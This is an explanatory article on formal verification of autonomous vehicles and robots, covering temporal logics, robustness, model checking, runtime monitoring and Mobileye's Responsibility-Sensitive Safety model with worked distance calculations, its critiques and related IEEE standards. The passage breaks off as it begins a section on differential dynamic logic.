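# Formal verification of safe and responsible behaviour in autonomous vehicles and robots

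## What a formal specification states and what a proof of it shows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a model of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement, usually a logical formula, of what the system must or must not do. Computer scientists developed the methods for programs and digital circuits, and control engineers and roboticists later adopted them for machines that move. According to the survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), engineers wrote the first proofs about automated cars by hand in the 1990s, and these dealt with one car following another along a lane.

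Testing is enough for many engineered products, but Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that it is not enough for autonomous robots, which depend on complicated decision-making software and increasingly work where a mistake can injure someone. A proof covers every behaviour of the model, including those nobody thought to test, while a test drive covers only the situations that came up.

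Researchers began by verifying that vehicles and robots avoid collisions, and have since moved on to responsible behaviour, which includes giving way, obeying traffic law and not being the party at fault. In a mathematical model, "responsible" names a defined property, but courts and newspapers use the word to judge a person or a company. A judge is not bound by the engineer's definition.

### From an English sentence to a formula

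Take the requirement "the car keeps a safe distance". Any driver understands it, and no computer can check it as it stands.

A specification of safe distance must define whether the distance is measured from bumper to bumper or between the centres of the two vehicles, and what minimum is safe. Twenty metres is ample in a car park but too short at motorway speeds, so a serious specification makes the minimum depend on speed, as does the formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe distances from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The specification must also state whether the distance has to be kept for the next ten seconds, for the whole journey, or at every moment except just after another car has cut in.

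The right distance also depends on what the car is keeping its distance from. The vehicle directly ahead is the easy case. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which combinations of distance and approach speed avoid looking dangerous to a pedestrian, and these cannot be worked out from braking physics.

The hardest choice is what to assume about the behaviour of other people and vehicles. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives "the robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example of a statement whose truth depends on both parties. Even if the robot stands still, the person can walk up to it. Proving such a statement requires an assumption about the other party, such as the person's speed or, for a vehicle, how hard the car in front can brake.

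Two companies could each prove that their car keeps a safe distance and yet prove quite different things, because "safe distance" can be defined in different ways. One definition, simple enough to calculate with, requires the gap between the front bumper of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under examination) and the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead in its lane to remain at least 20 m for 10 seconds.

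### Three logics for statements about time

Traffic rules are about order and duration, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" (globally), F means "eventually", and U means "until". Formulas are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state of the traffic scene at one moment, such as "is in the same lane as". A whole formula is true or false of a trace, which is a recorded or simulated sequence of these states.

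Linear temporal logic (LTL) orders events without measuring how long they take. Mehdipour and colleagues offer this driving example, with the abbreviations spelled out:

G (pedestrian on road → (slowing down U pedestrian on pavement))

Read literally, the formula "at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement" can be false even when the car behaves well. "A until B" holds only if B eventually comes true, so a pedestrian who never leaves the road makes the formula false. A car that has already stopped for her also breaks the rule, unless "slowing down" is defined to include standing still. Much of the work of specification consists of finding such problems before a machine applies the formula literally.

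Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time limits to the operators. In the same survey, the requirement that the car slow down and come to a complete stop within five seconds becomes:

slowing down U[0,5] stopped

Signal temporal logic (STL) goes one step further and replaces plain yes-or-no propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals such as speed and distance. Maler and Ničković introduced it in 2004 as an extension of MTL, for checking simulated traces with both analogue and digital parts. A speed limit in STL is G[0,T] (v(t) < vmax), where T is the length of the drive. The distance rule above, with d(t) for the gap at time t, is:

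G[0,10] (d(t) − 20 ≥ 0)

Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road. One of its main attractions is that an STL formula yields a number as well as a true-or-false result. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, also lists this as a key advantage.

### Robustness: by how much a rule holds

The robustness of a formula on a given trace is a number. Tumova and colleagues give the rules for computing it. For a single inequality, robustness is the amount by which the left side exceeds zero. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of the two values. "Always" takes the minimum over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

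Suppose the ego vehicle closes in on the car ahead and then drops back:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 31 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 28 | 33 |
| Gap − 20 (m) | 11 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

If 23 m is the smallest gap during the ten seconds, including between readings, the robustness of the distance rule is 23 − 20 = 3 m. If the gap had shrunk to 17 m, the robustness would be −3 m.

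*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) states that the number's sign gives the verdict and its size gives a tolerance for error. The trace satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. Any other trace that differs from this one by less than 3 m at every instant also satisfies the rule, so the verdict holds if the distance sensor's error was always less than 3 m.

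The robustness value doesn't show how long a violation lasts. Because "always" takes the minimum, a car that dips to 17 m for a tenth of a second gets the same −3 m as a car that stays at 17 m for the full ten seconds. Combining rules is also awkward, because 3 metres and 2 metres per second can't be compared until someone puts them on a common scale. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) presents robustness as helpful for laws that require something like a "sufficient" distance, because it gives a margin. That margin is always relative to a threshold that a person picked, and the calculation can't show whether 20 m was the right one.

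### Safety, liveness and the parked car

Computer scientists divide specifications into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. The safety property is that the north-south and east-west lights are never green together, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green.

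In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact. If a trace violates a safety property, the violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. However a trace begins, though, it can still go on to satisfy a liveness property. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "A until B" combines the liveness property that B must eventually occur with the safety property that A must hold for as long as B has not occurred.

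Alpern and Schneider note that, as a consequence, a safety property can never require something to happen sometime, as opposed to always. A car that is parked and switched off never exceeds the speed limit, runs a red light, drifts out of its lane or drives into a pedestrian, so it satisfies all of those specifications while being useless for transport. It can still violate other safety properties, for example because it is standing where stopping is forbidden, or because another driver pulls in 5 m ahead of it, which breaks the 20 m rule. But standing still is often the easiest way to comply, so anyone shown a proof of safety should ask what else the vehicle has to achieve.

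Adding "the car eventually reaches its destination" rules out a car that stays parked forever, but the requirement is weak in practice because a car that has been parked for a year could still set off. Engineers therefore add deadlines. "The car reaches its destination within ten minutes" is a safety property by the 1985 definition, even though a parked car fails it, because a missed deadline cannot be undone later.

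The formal term "safety" also has little to do with danger. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example "stay in lane for all times", which is formally a safety specification but not a safety requirement, because changing lanes is acceptable in many situations. Every verification paper in their survey dealt with safety specifications in this formal sense, and they described methods for verifying more complicated rules as still at an early stage.

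### Three ways of checking

In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and a program searches every state the model can reach for an execution that breaks the formula. If the program finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, which is often more useful to the designer than a clean result. Otherwise, the formula holds for every execution of the model. The search can become very large, since thirty on-off variables allow more than a billion combinations. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so they have to be grouped into coarse categories before the search can start. According to Bartocci and colleagues, model checking for STL is undecidable in general even for simple classes of systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Luckcuck and colleagues nevertheless found model checking more often than any other method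 in robotics papers from 2007 to 2018. They suspect this is partly because it is easy to explain to people who have never used formal methods.

In theorem proving, a person derives the property from a description of the system by rules of logic, usually with software that checks each step. Proofs of safety properties typically use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it always holds. Proofs of liveness properties need a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of junctions left on the route. A successful proof covers infinitely many cases at once, such as all starting speeds within a range or any number of other vehicles. It can also treat continuous motion directly, for instance with hybrid programs, which combine control decisions with differential equations. However, theorem proving takes a lot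 of human work. Luckcuck and colleagues found theorem provers much less common than model checkers and attributed this to the expertise that theorem provers require. Most theorem provers are also not fully automatic, which generally rules out running them in a moving car.

Runtime monitoring checks a single execution rather than all possible ones. A monitor evaluates the formula on a trace, either afterwards from a recording (offline) or as the data arrive (online). Bartocci and colleagues describe this as a much easier problem, with methods whose running time grows only linearly with the length of a recorded trace. An online monitor often has to return "unknown" because the trace is incomplete. Five seconds into the ten-second distance rule, with a smallest gap of 23 m so far, the final robustness can be at most 3 m but could still fall to any lower value. A single reading of 19 m would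 violate the rule. The monitor guarantees a correct verdict only for the trace it reads, and only if the sensor data are correct. Its practical value depends on whether the vehicle can still respond when the monitor reports a problem. Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof made earlier by one of the other methods.

### If the assumptions hold and the model fits

A proof of either kind shows that the property holds if the assumptions hold and the model fits the real machine and its surroundings. Manas and colleagues likewise describe the guarantees from proofs about formalised traffic rules as applying "under given assumptions".

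A simple calculation shows how much a proof can depend on the first "if". Two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The driver or computer in the rear car takes one second to react when the front car brakes, and both cars brake at 8 m/s². The front car needs 25 m to stop. The rear car covers 20 m while reacting and another 25 m while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 20 m, and the 23 m from the table leaves 3 m to spare. This is a small proof that the cars will not collide. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 5 m/s², it needs 60 m to stop and the required gap rises to 35 m, so at 23 m it hits the car in front. The first calculation is still correct, but only for a rear car that can brake at 8 m/s².

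Assumptions about other people's behaviour are harder to check than assumptions about tyres. Some of the proofs reviewed by Mehdipour and colleagues assume that every vehicle on the road is automated, and others that the car ahead moves at constant speed. Mehdipour and colleagues warn that such results would not necessarily prove safety in mixed traffic. Another common assumption is that the car ahead stays in its lane. If it swerves out, it may reveal a stationary vehicle that is too close to avoid by braking.

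An automated car that assumes the worst about everybody can hardly move. Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for an underwater robot whose planner needs a bound on the currents. If the bound is too high, there may be no feasible plan, but if it is too low, the result might be catastrophic failure. Designers of automated cars face this choice when they choose what to assume about how suddenly a pedestrian may step off the kerb.

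The second "if", that the model fits, can fail in several ways. Sensors measure positions with error and sometimes mistake one kind of object for another. The vehicle does not follow its planned path exactly. The program that runs on the vehicle may not match the verified model, a gap that Luckcuck and colleagues call the "last link" and list among the field's open limitations. Mehdipour and colleagues hold that verification applies to the real system, and not just its mathematical model, only if it accounts for all sources of real-world uncertainty, and they think there is too little research on whether models match real vehicles. Bartocci and colleagues write that complete formal verification of machines that interact with the physical world is "impossible, if not meaningless".

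A proof still seems useful, because it replaces the question of whether a car is safe, which nobody can answer, with a list of conditions that engineers can test one at a time. If a car with a correct proof breaks the rule it was proved to follow, at least one of those conditions was false, and investigators can check the list to find out which. The rule itself was wrong if the car followed it and still hurt someone.

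### Faults, decisions and responsibility

The car industry distinguishes functional safety from the safety of driving decisions. Functional safety concerns faults in hardware and software, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a brake controller that stops responding. A car in which every component works as designed can still pull out in front of a motorcycle because its planning software treated the gap as large enough. Proofs about distances and right of way address such decisions, and they normally assume that the brakes work.

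Responsibility for harm can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility means that someone's conduct contributed to the harm. Moral responsibility means that the person deserves blame for it, which usually requires some knowledge and control. Legal responsibility means that the law makes someone answer for it through compensation or punishment. Someone can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a cyclist has caused the injury, but few would blame him. A delivery firm may have to pay for a crash caused by an employee's carelessness, even though its managers did nothing wrong. An automated car can cause harm, but it is doubtful that it can deserve blame, and courts look for a person or company to hold liable.

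In accident law, a duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Negligence is a breach of that duty that causes harm. Product liability is a manufacturer's or seller's liability for harm that a defective product causes. In many countries, it does not require proof that anyone was careless.

The word "reasonable" in those definitions is hard to formalise. Legal philosophers say such terms have open texture, meaning that their application to new cases is not settled in advance. A court decides each case after the event, knowing the facts. An engineer writing a formula has to decide beforehand how the term applies to every trace, using exact distances. The engineer may define the responsible party in a collision as the vehicle that first let its gap fall below 20 m, and a computer can then always identify that vehicle. A judge may still ask why the threshold was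 20 m, and whether a careful driver would have left more room in the rain.

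## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for the duty of care

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a formula that includes speed, braking and reaction time, instead of a fixed threshold such as 20 m. They presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, although somebody else may still crash into it.

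### Why Mobileye rejected proof by miles driven

Companies often support safety claims by citing how far their cars have driven and how rarely they crashed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how far cars would have to drive to justify such a claim. They put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at one per million hours, and thought the public would accept automated cars only if they were a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. A fleet of 1,000 test cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need more than 800 years to cover that distance. Testing the cars against the human rate would take 30 million miles, which the same fleet could cover in 300 days.

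Even then, a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a car has one fatal accident per billion hours on average. By a lemma in the 2017 paper, the chance of seeing none in a billion hours is at least 13%, and for events this rare it is actually about 37%. A tester who saw no fatal accident could not tell this car from a perfect one. Any change to the planning software might also introduce a new fault, so the hours would have to be counted again from zero.

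Simulated miles are cheaper, but someone has to show that the simulated drivers react as real ones would. A simulator that accurately predicts accidents for one version of the software may fail for the next if the new version confuses human drivers with an odd manoeuvre that nobody thought to simulate.

These objections apply fully only to the billion-hour target, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based on airbags and aviation standards, not on any law about cars. They also still needed data, because their proof covers driving decisions but not the car's sensing, which they planned to validate on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

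### Five rules and two distances

Nobody can prove that a car will never be in an accident. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, a car may have vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, a position it can be sure of avoiding only by staying off the road. If those vehicles all close in, nothing the car's computer does can prevent a collision.

Human drivers manage by assuming that other people will behave within reason, and RSS fixes these assumptions in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation to be sound, in that it agrees with how people understand the duty of care, and useful, in that the car does not drive so timidly that it blocks traffic. They also wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car complies with it. They began with five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

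1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, and never take it by force.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

A computer cannot check these any more than it can check "keep a safe distance", so RSS defines two safe distances between each pair of cars, one along the road and one across it. A situation is dangerous when the cars are closer than the safe distance in both directions at once, since they can collide only if they are close in both. From that moment, RSS requires a "proper response", usually braking.

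The proper response depends on how the danger arose. If two cars in the same lane get too close, the rear car must brake. If two cars side by side drift toward each other, both must stop moving sideways, and a car already going straight has nothing more to do. Under RSS, the rear driver is therefore not automatically to blame when another car cuts in sharply.

Right of way gives one route priority over another, but it does not permit a car to hit others who are in the way. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The fifth rule adds an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve, for cases where the other party fails to respond properly, but the manoeuvre must not break the basic rules towards anyone else.

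### The distance formula

The simplest case is two cars driving the same way in a single lane. The gap between them has to be at least:

dmin = vr ρ + ½ a ρ² + (vr + a ρ)² / (2b) − vf² / (2B)

or zero, if the result is negative. Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The other letters, which are simpler than the original notation, stand for rates of acceleration and braking. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

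The formula compares two stopping distances in the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as B allows just as the rear car is speeding up. During the response time, the rear car covers vr ρ at its original speed, plus ½ a ρ² because it is accelerating. It has then reached a speed of vr + a ρ, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

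Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values from a study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated the model on recordings of everyday driving. The response time is 0.3 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the four terms give:

9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 70 m

Most of this is the rear car's braking distance, which is long because Hasuo interprets b as the hardest comfortable braking, whereas the front car may make an emergency stop.

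### The inductive argument

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front, however long it drives. They showed that each safe stretch of the journey leads to another.

The rear car may set off only if the gap is safe, so the journey begins without danger. A collision can't happen unless the gap first shrinks below dmin. At the moment the gap does so, it is still almost exactly dmin, which by definition is enough room for a car that reacts within ρ and then brakes by at least b. If the rear car does this, either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops without touching the one in front and stays there until the gap is safe. Either way the danger passes without a collision, and the same argument applies to the rest of the journey.

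The car's computer only has to compare the present gap with dmin, not predict the next ten minutes of traffic. Hasuo considers this the crucial feature of RSS, since it reduces a question about future safety to a condition that a computer can check now.

The argument also extends to crowded roads. The computer works out the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on acceleration. These limits never conflict, because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. If a driver had to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the proof to several lanes, junctions and blocked views, and concluded that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, a result they call "utopia". Later work has checked parts of the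 model more formally. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the safety conditions are optimal.

### Who should choose the numbers

The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. The table shows the gap for the example with both cars at 30 m/s, and the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were 5 m long and kept exactly that gap.

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
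|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 70 m | 2.3 | 1,440 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 187 m | 6.2 | 560 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming a response time of one second covers slow computers as well as fast ones, and assuming braking of only 2 m/s² covers roads too slippery for 4 m/s², so the proof holds in more conditions. But a gap of 187 m is about three times what drivers would leave under the "two-second rule", which Mobileye mentions as the way humans judge a safe distance, and other drivers would keep moving into the space.

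The safe distance also depends on how hard the engineer assumes the front car can brake. To allow for any braking, the engineer must treat that car as if it were stationary, which requires a gap of 126 m. If the engineer assumes that it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², 51 m is enough. The proof is equally valid in both cases, although many cars can brake harder than 6 m/s². If both cars brake at 10 m/s², the formula allows a gap of 11 m at motorway speed, which few driving instructors would consider careful.

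A wrong assumption can cause a collision. The 70 m gap allows for front braking of 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops 11 m shorter than expected, and the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h even though it responds exactly as RSS requires.

A company that set its own parameters could therefore shorten the gaps its cars keep by expecting more of other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, possibly with different values for human drivers, automated cars and icy roads. This seems right, because deciding what a driver may assume about other people means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which mathematics can't settle. That decision may also differ between countries. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" that engineers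 can tune to what a society expects.

### Friction, slopes and unknown brakes

Even when the law sets the parameters, actual brakes and roads may fall short of them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the formula's physical assumptions. Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, and Intel funded the research, so the criticisms came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

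Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum grip is the force pressing the car onto the road multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which depends on the tyre and the road surface. On a descent, the force pressing the car onto the road is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car forwards. With a coefficient of 0.5, which is plausible for a wet road, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on the level but at only 3.9 m/s² on a downhill slope of one in ten, which is less than the 4 m/s² in the example. With a coefficient of 0.1, as on ice, the brakes can't slow the car on that slope at all.

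Cornering also uses grip, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. A car that takes a bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s needs 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which leaves about 2.8 m/s² for braking on the wet, level road.

The rear car's computer also cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that this can depend on upgraded brakes, better tyres and even the strength of the driver's leg. Most vehicles are not built to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but they doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. A car that hits a fallen boulder also stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The road surface may also differ between the two cars, as when the front car brakes on a strip cleared of snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

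A car designed for the worst combination of brakes and road surface would keep such a long gap, even on a dry road, that hardly anyone would buy it. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for many such combinations. It ranged from 1.4 m, when the rear car brakes far better than the front car, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. If the rear car could brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, 40.5 m was enough.

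One proposal is to divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, into many small domains. A flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour could be one domain, and a hill with patches of ice another. Engineers would prove safety for the worst case in each domain, and the car would switch domains as conditions changed, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

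The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has picked the right domain. Koopman and colleagues suggest choosing the domain by updating probabilities as evidence comes in. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the car should raise its estimate of the chance that a child will follow, and slow right down. They left the full mathematics of switching to future work, so the guarantee for a whole journey still depends on an unproven estimate. The division into small domains does help with testing, because engineers can try the worst case of each one on a test track.

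### A collision that the original formula misses

Koopman and colleagues also found cases where the formula itself gives too short a gap. It compares where the two cars stop, but they can collide before then.

Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car, perhaps a loaded lorry, travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and does not accelerate during that time. The original formula requires a gap of 15 + 56.25 − 50 = 21.25 m, so a gap of 22 m satisfies it. The table shows what happens after the front car starts to brake.

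| Time (s) | Rear car's speed (m/s) | Front car's speed (m/s) | Distance closed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 18 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 10 | 21.5 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 6 | 23.5 |

The rear car closes 23.5 m on the front car before their speeds are equal. The initial gap is only 22 m, so it hits the front car after about 2.6 s. According to the formula, the rear car stops 0.75 m behind the front car, but the two would collide before then.

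The corrected formula adds the distance closed during the response time to the distance closed from then until the speeds are equal. It applies if the rear car is still faster at the end of the response time and brakes better than the front car. Koopman and colleagues confirmed the original formula in all other cases.

The original proof is correct because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state this assumption in the middle of the proof rather than in the lemma that contains the formula, where an engineer would look for it. Hasuo lists it among the conditions and calls it crucial. The assumption holds as long as a regulator sets one low value for b and one high value for B. It can fail if an engineer makes the values more realistic, for instance by lowering B behind a heavy lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest raising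 b for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

### Is a car that obeys the rules ever responsible?

In RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it follows the five rules. He offers this as an answer to a commercial problem for manufacturers of automated cars, who do not know how far their liability extends.

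His safety theorem establishes that no collision occurs if the gap is safe at the start and the rear car responds properly. He has no theorem for responsibility, only what he calls an informal argument, because the five rules are not mathematical statements. He argues that the safety theorem covers the first and fifth rules and that the other three do not apply to two cars in a single lane. This is a reasonable case that the car kept the rules, but someone could still blame the car or its maker. A product liability claim, for example, may succeed even if the car broke none of the rules.

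The definition also gives odd results in some cases. In the collision described earlier, the front car braked at 10 m/s² although the parameters allowed for only 8 m/s². Under RSS, the front car must stay within that limit, so its driver is responsible for being hit from behind. If she braked because a child had run into the road, a court would be very unlikely to agree.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian who waits at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. The car may continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop and is hit, they hold that the car is not responsible. This may be right for an attentive adult, but a driver who saw a toddler or a swaying drunk at the kerb would slow down. British law, for example, judges drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver. In RSS, priority depends on the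 type of road and the traffic lights, not on who is standing at the kerb.

In another of their examples, no one is clearly responsible under the model. A car swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle. The car behind had kept a safe distance, but it has traffic alongside and hits the stationary vehicle. RSS allowed the following car to assume that the car in front was also keeping a safe distance. The swerving car broke the rules but was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether anyone can blame it. Somebody injured in the stationary vehicle would still expect compensation.

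A car can also break the rules even when its planning is correct. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the first rule cannot be guaranteed if the car's sensors miss the vehicle ahead. The car then fails to brake and is responsible for the crash under RSS. Most people would agree, but a proof about the planning software would not have prevented the crash.

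RSS is more convincing as a source of evidence. Hasuo argues that a company which can show that its car met the mathematical conditions has strong evidence that the car acted responsibly. A record showing that the car kept its distance and braked in time would surely help a court, provided the court accepted the parameters as reasonable.

### IEEE 2846 and reasonable assumptions

In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering society that publishes technical standards, released IEEE 2846, a standard on what designers may assume about other people. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the working group for more than two years, until Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over in 2022, according to a status report from IEEE (2022).

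It applies to any model of safe driving that depends on assumptions about other road users, and does not require the use of RSS. For each of several common situations, it lists the assumptions a designer has to consider. For a car behind another vehicle, the list contains only the other vehicle's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, a sample list includes the person's walking speed, how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond.

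The standard gives these limits as symbols, without numerical values. A designer has to assume some maximum braking for the vehicle in front, but may choose the value. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the working group's overview, IEEE (2022), defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition leaves much room for disagreement. The research review that accompanies the standard includes an average speed of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at one kind of crossing and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across a junction. Only an elite sprinter reaches the higher speed, and a car designed to allow for it from every pedestrian would have to drive very slowly in town.

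In January 2022 the working group knew of only two assumptions of this kind in regulations. Germany let designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which increases the gap in the 30 m/s example from 70 m to 81 m. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE's working group states that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. In April 2025 IEEE published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the missing values. Developers still choose the values themselves, so neither document is the regulation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for.

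### Fitting the parameters to human driving

Researchers have used traffic recordings to look for suitable parameter values. *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) surveyed proposed extensions of RSS, analyses of its parameters and critiques. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites a detailed method for choosing the safe-distance parameters from HighD, a set of recordings of German motorways, and a calibration for cars that cut in with little time to spare.

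*SafeCast* (2025) forecasts the movements of surrounding vehicles. It infers each vehicle's acceleration and braking limits from its recent path, because these limits vary with weather, road surface and driving style. It uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways. In the 30 m/s example, increasing the response time from 0.3 s to 0.8 s would lengthen the gap from 70 m to 93 m.

Setting the parameters from recordings makes an automated car less likely to drive far more timidly than everyone around it. But the duty of care concerns how people ought to drive, which recordings of their driving cannot show. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers at 30 m/s often keep much less than 45 m from the car in front. A company that adjusted the parameters until RSS accepted those gaps would be formalising ordinary driving, including tailgating.

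### RSS in products and standards in 2025–2026

The IEEE group is still working on the assumptions. Its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026), announces an amendment to the standard, 2846a, which adds scenarios and road users. The report names eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Mobileye and Intel, the companies behind RSS, are not among them and apparently no longer have a vote. Four more companies, which the report does not name, take part without a vote.

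China has a standard closer to RSS itself. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance approved standard 0116-2019, whose definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response come from RSS.

Public evidence about cars on the road is scarcer. Koopman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that RSS was running in the test fleet of Intel and Mobileye. In the same year Mobileye's *Vision Zero* paper proposed a variant for cars with human drivers, using mild automatic braking that most drivers would tolerate. In August 2026 Mobileye's web page on RSS still presented the five rules and the distance formula, but it did not name a production vehicle that uses them. It also still listed IEEE 2846 as "forthcoming", four years after publication.

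A proof for a complete car is a long way off. Hasuo attributes this to the machine learning in the driving software, which is very hard to verify, and to the huge number of traffic situations, each of which would need its own rule and proof. He recommends using RSS as a supervisor instead. A complex program drives the car while the gap is safe. When the gap is about to become too short, a simple program takes over and carries out the proper response. Engineers then have to verify only the simple program and the switch between the two, but this protects the car only in situations for which a rule exists.

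Researchers also use RSS to assess and test automated driving. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats its thresholds as one option for the safety metrics in J3237, a document from the vehicle engineers' association SAE. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test situations and describes it as widely adopted. But because the RSS distances are deliberately conservative, *ScenePilot* replaces them with shorter ones based on the vehicles' physical limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any connection delay would add to the response time, and at 30 m/s each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 m to the gap in the example.

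## Collision proofs for ground robots and cars in differential dynamic logic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their RSS proof by hand, and it relies on an assumption about braking that is easy to miss. A theorem prover rejects a proof that omits a necessary assumption. But to use one, engineers have to describe a vehicle's software and its motion in the same formal language, because where the vehicle stops depends on both when the software applies the brakes and how far the vehicle then travels.

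The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for this purpose. Its models are hybrid programs, which combine ordinary program steps with differential equations. His group built the theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, which check proofs in this logic.

### A robot that brakes or accelerates

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its controller runs at least once every ε (epsilon) seconds, and each time it either brakes at rate b or accelerates at rate A. With x for the robot's position, v for its speed and w for the position of the wall, a simple hybrid program for this robot is:

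((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗

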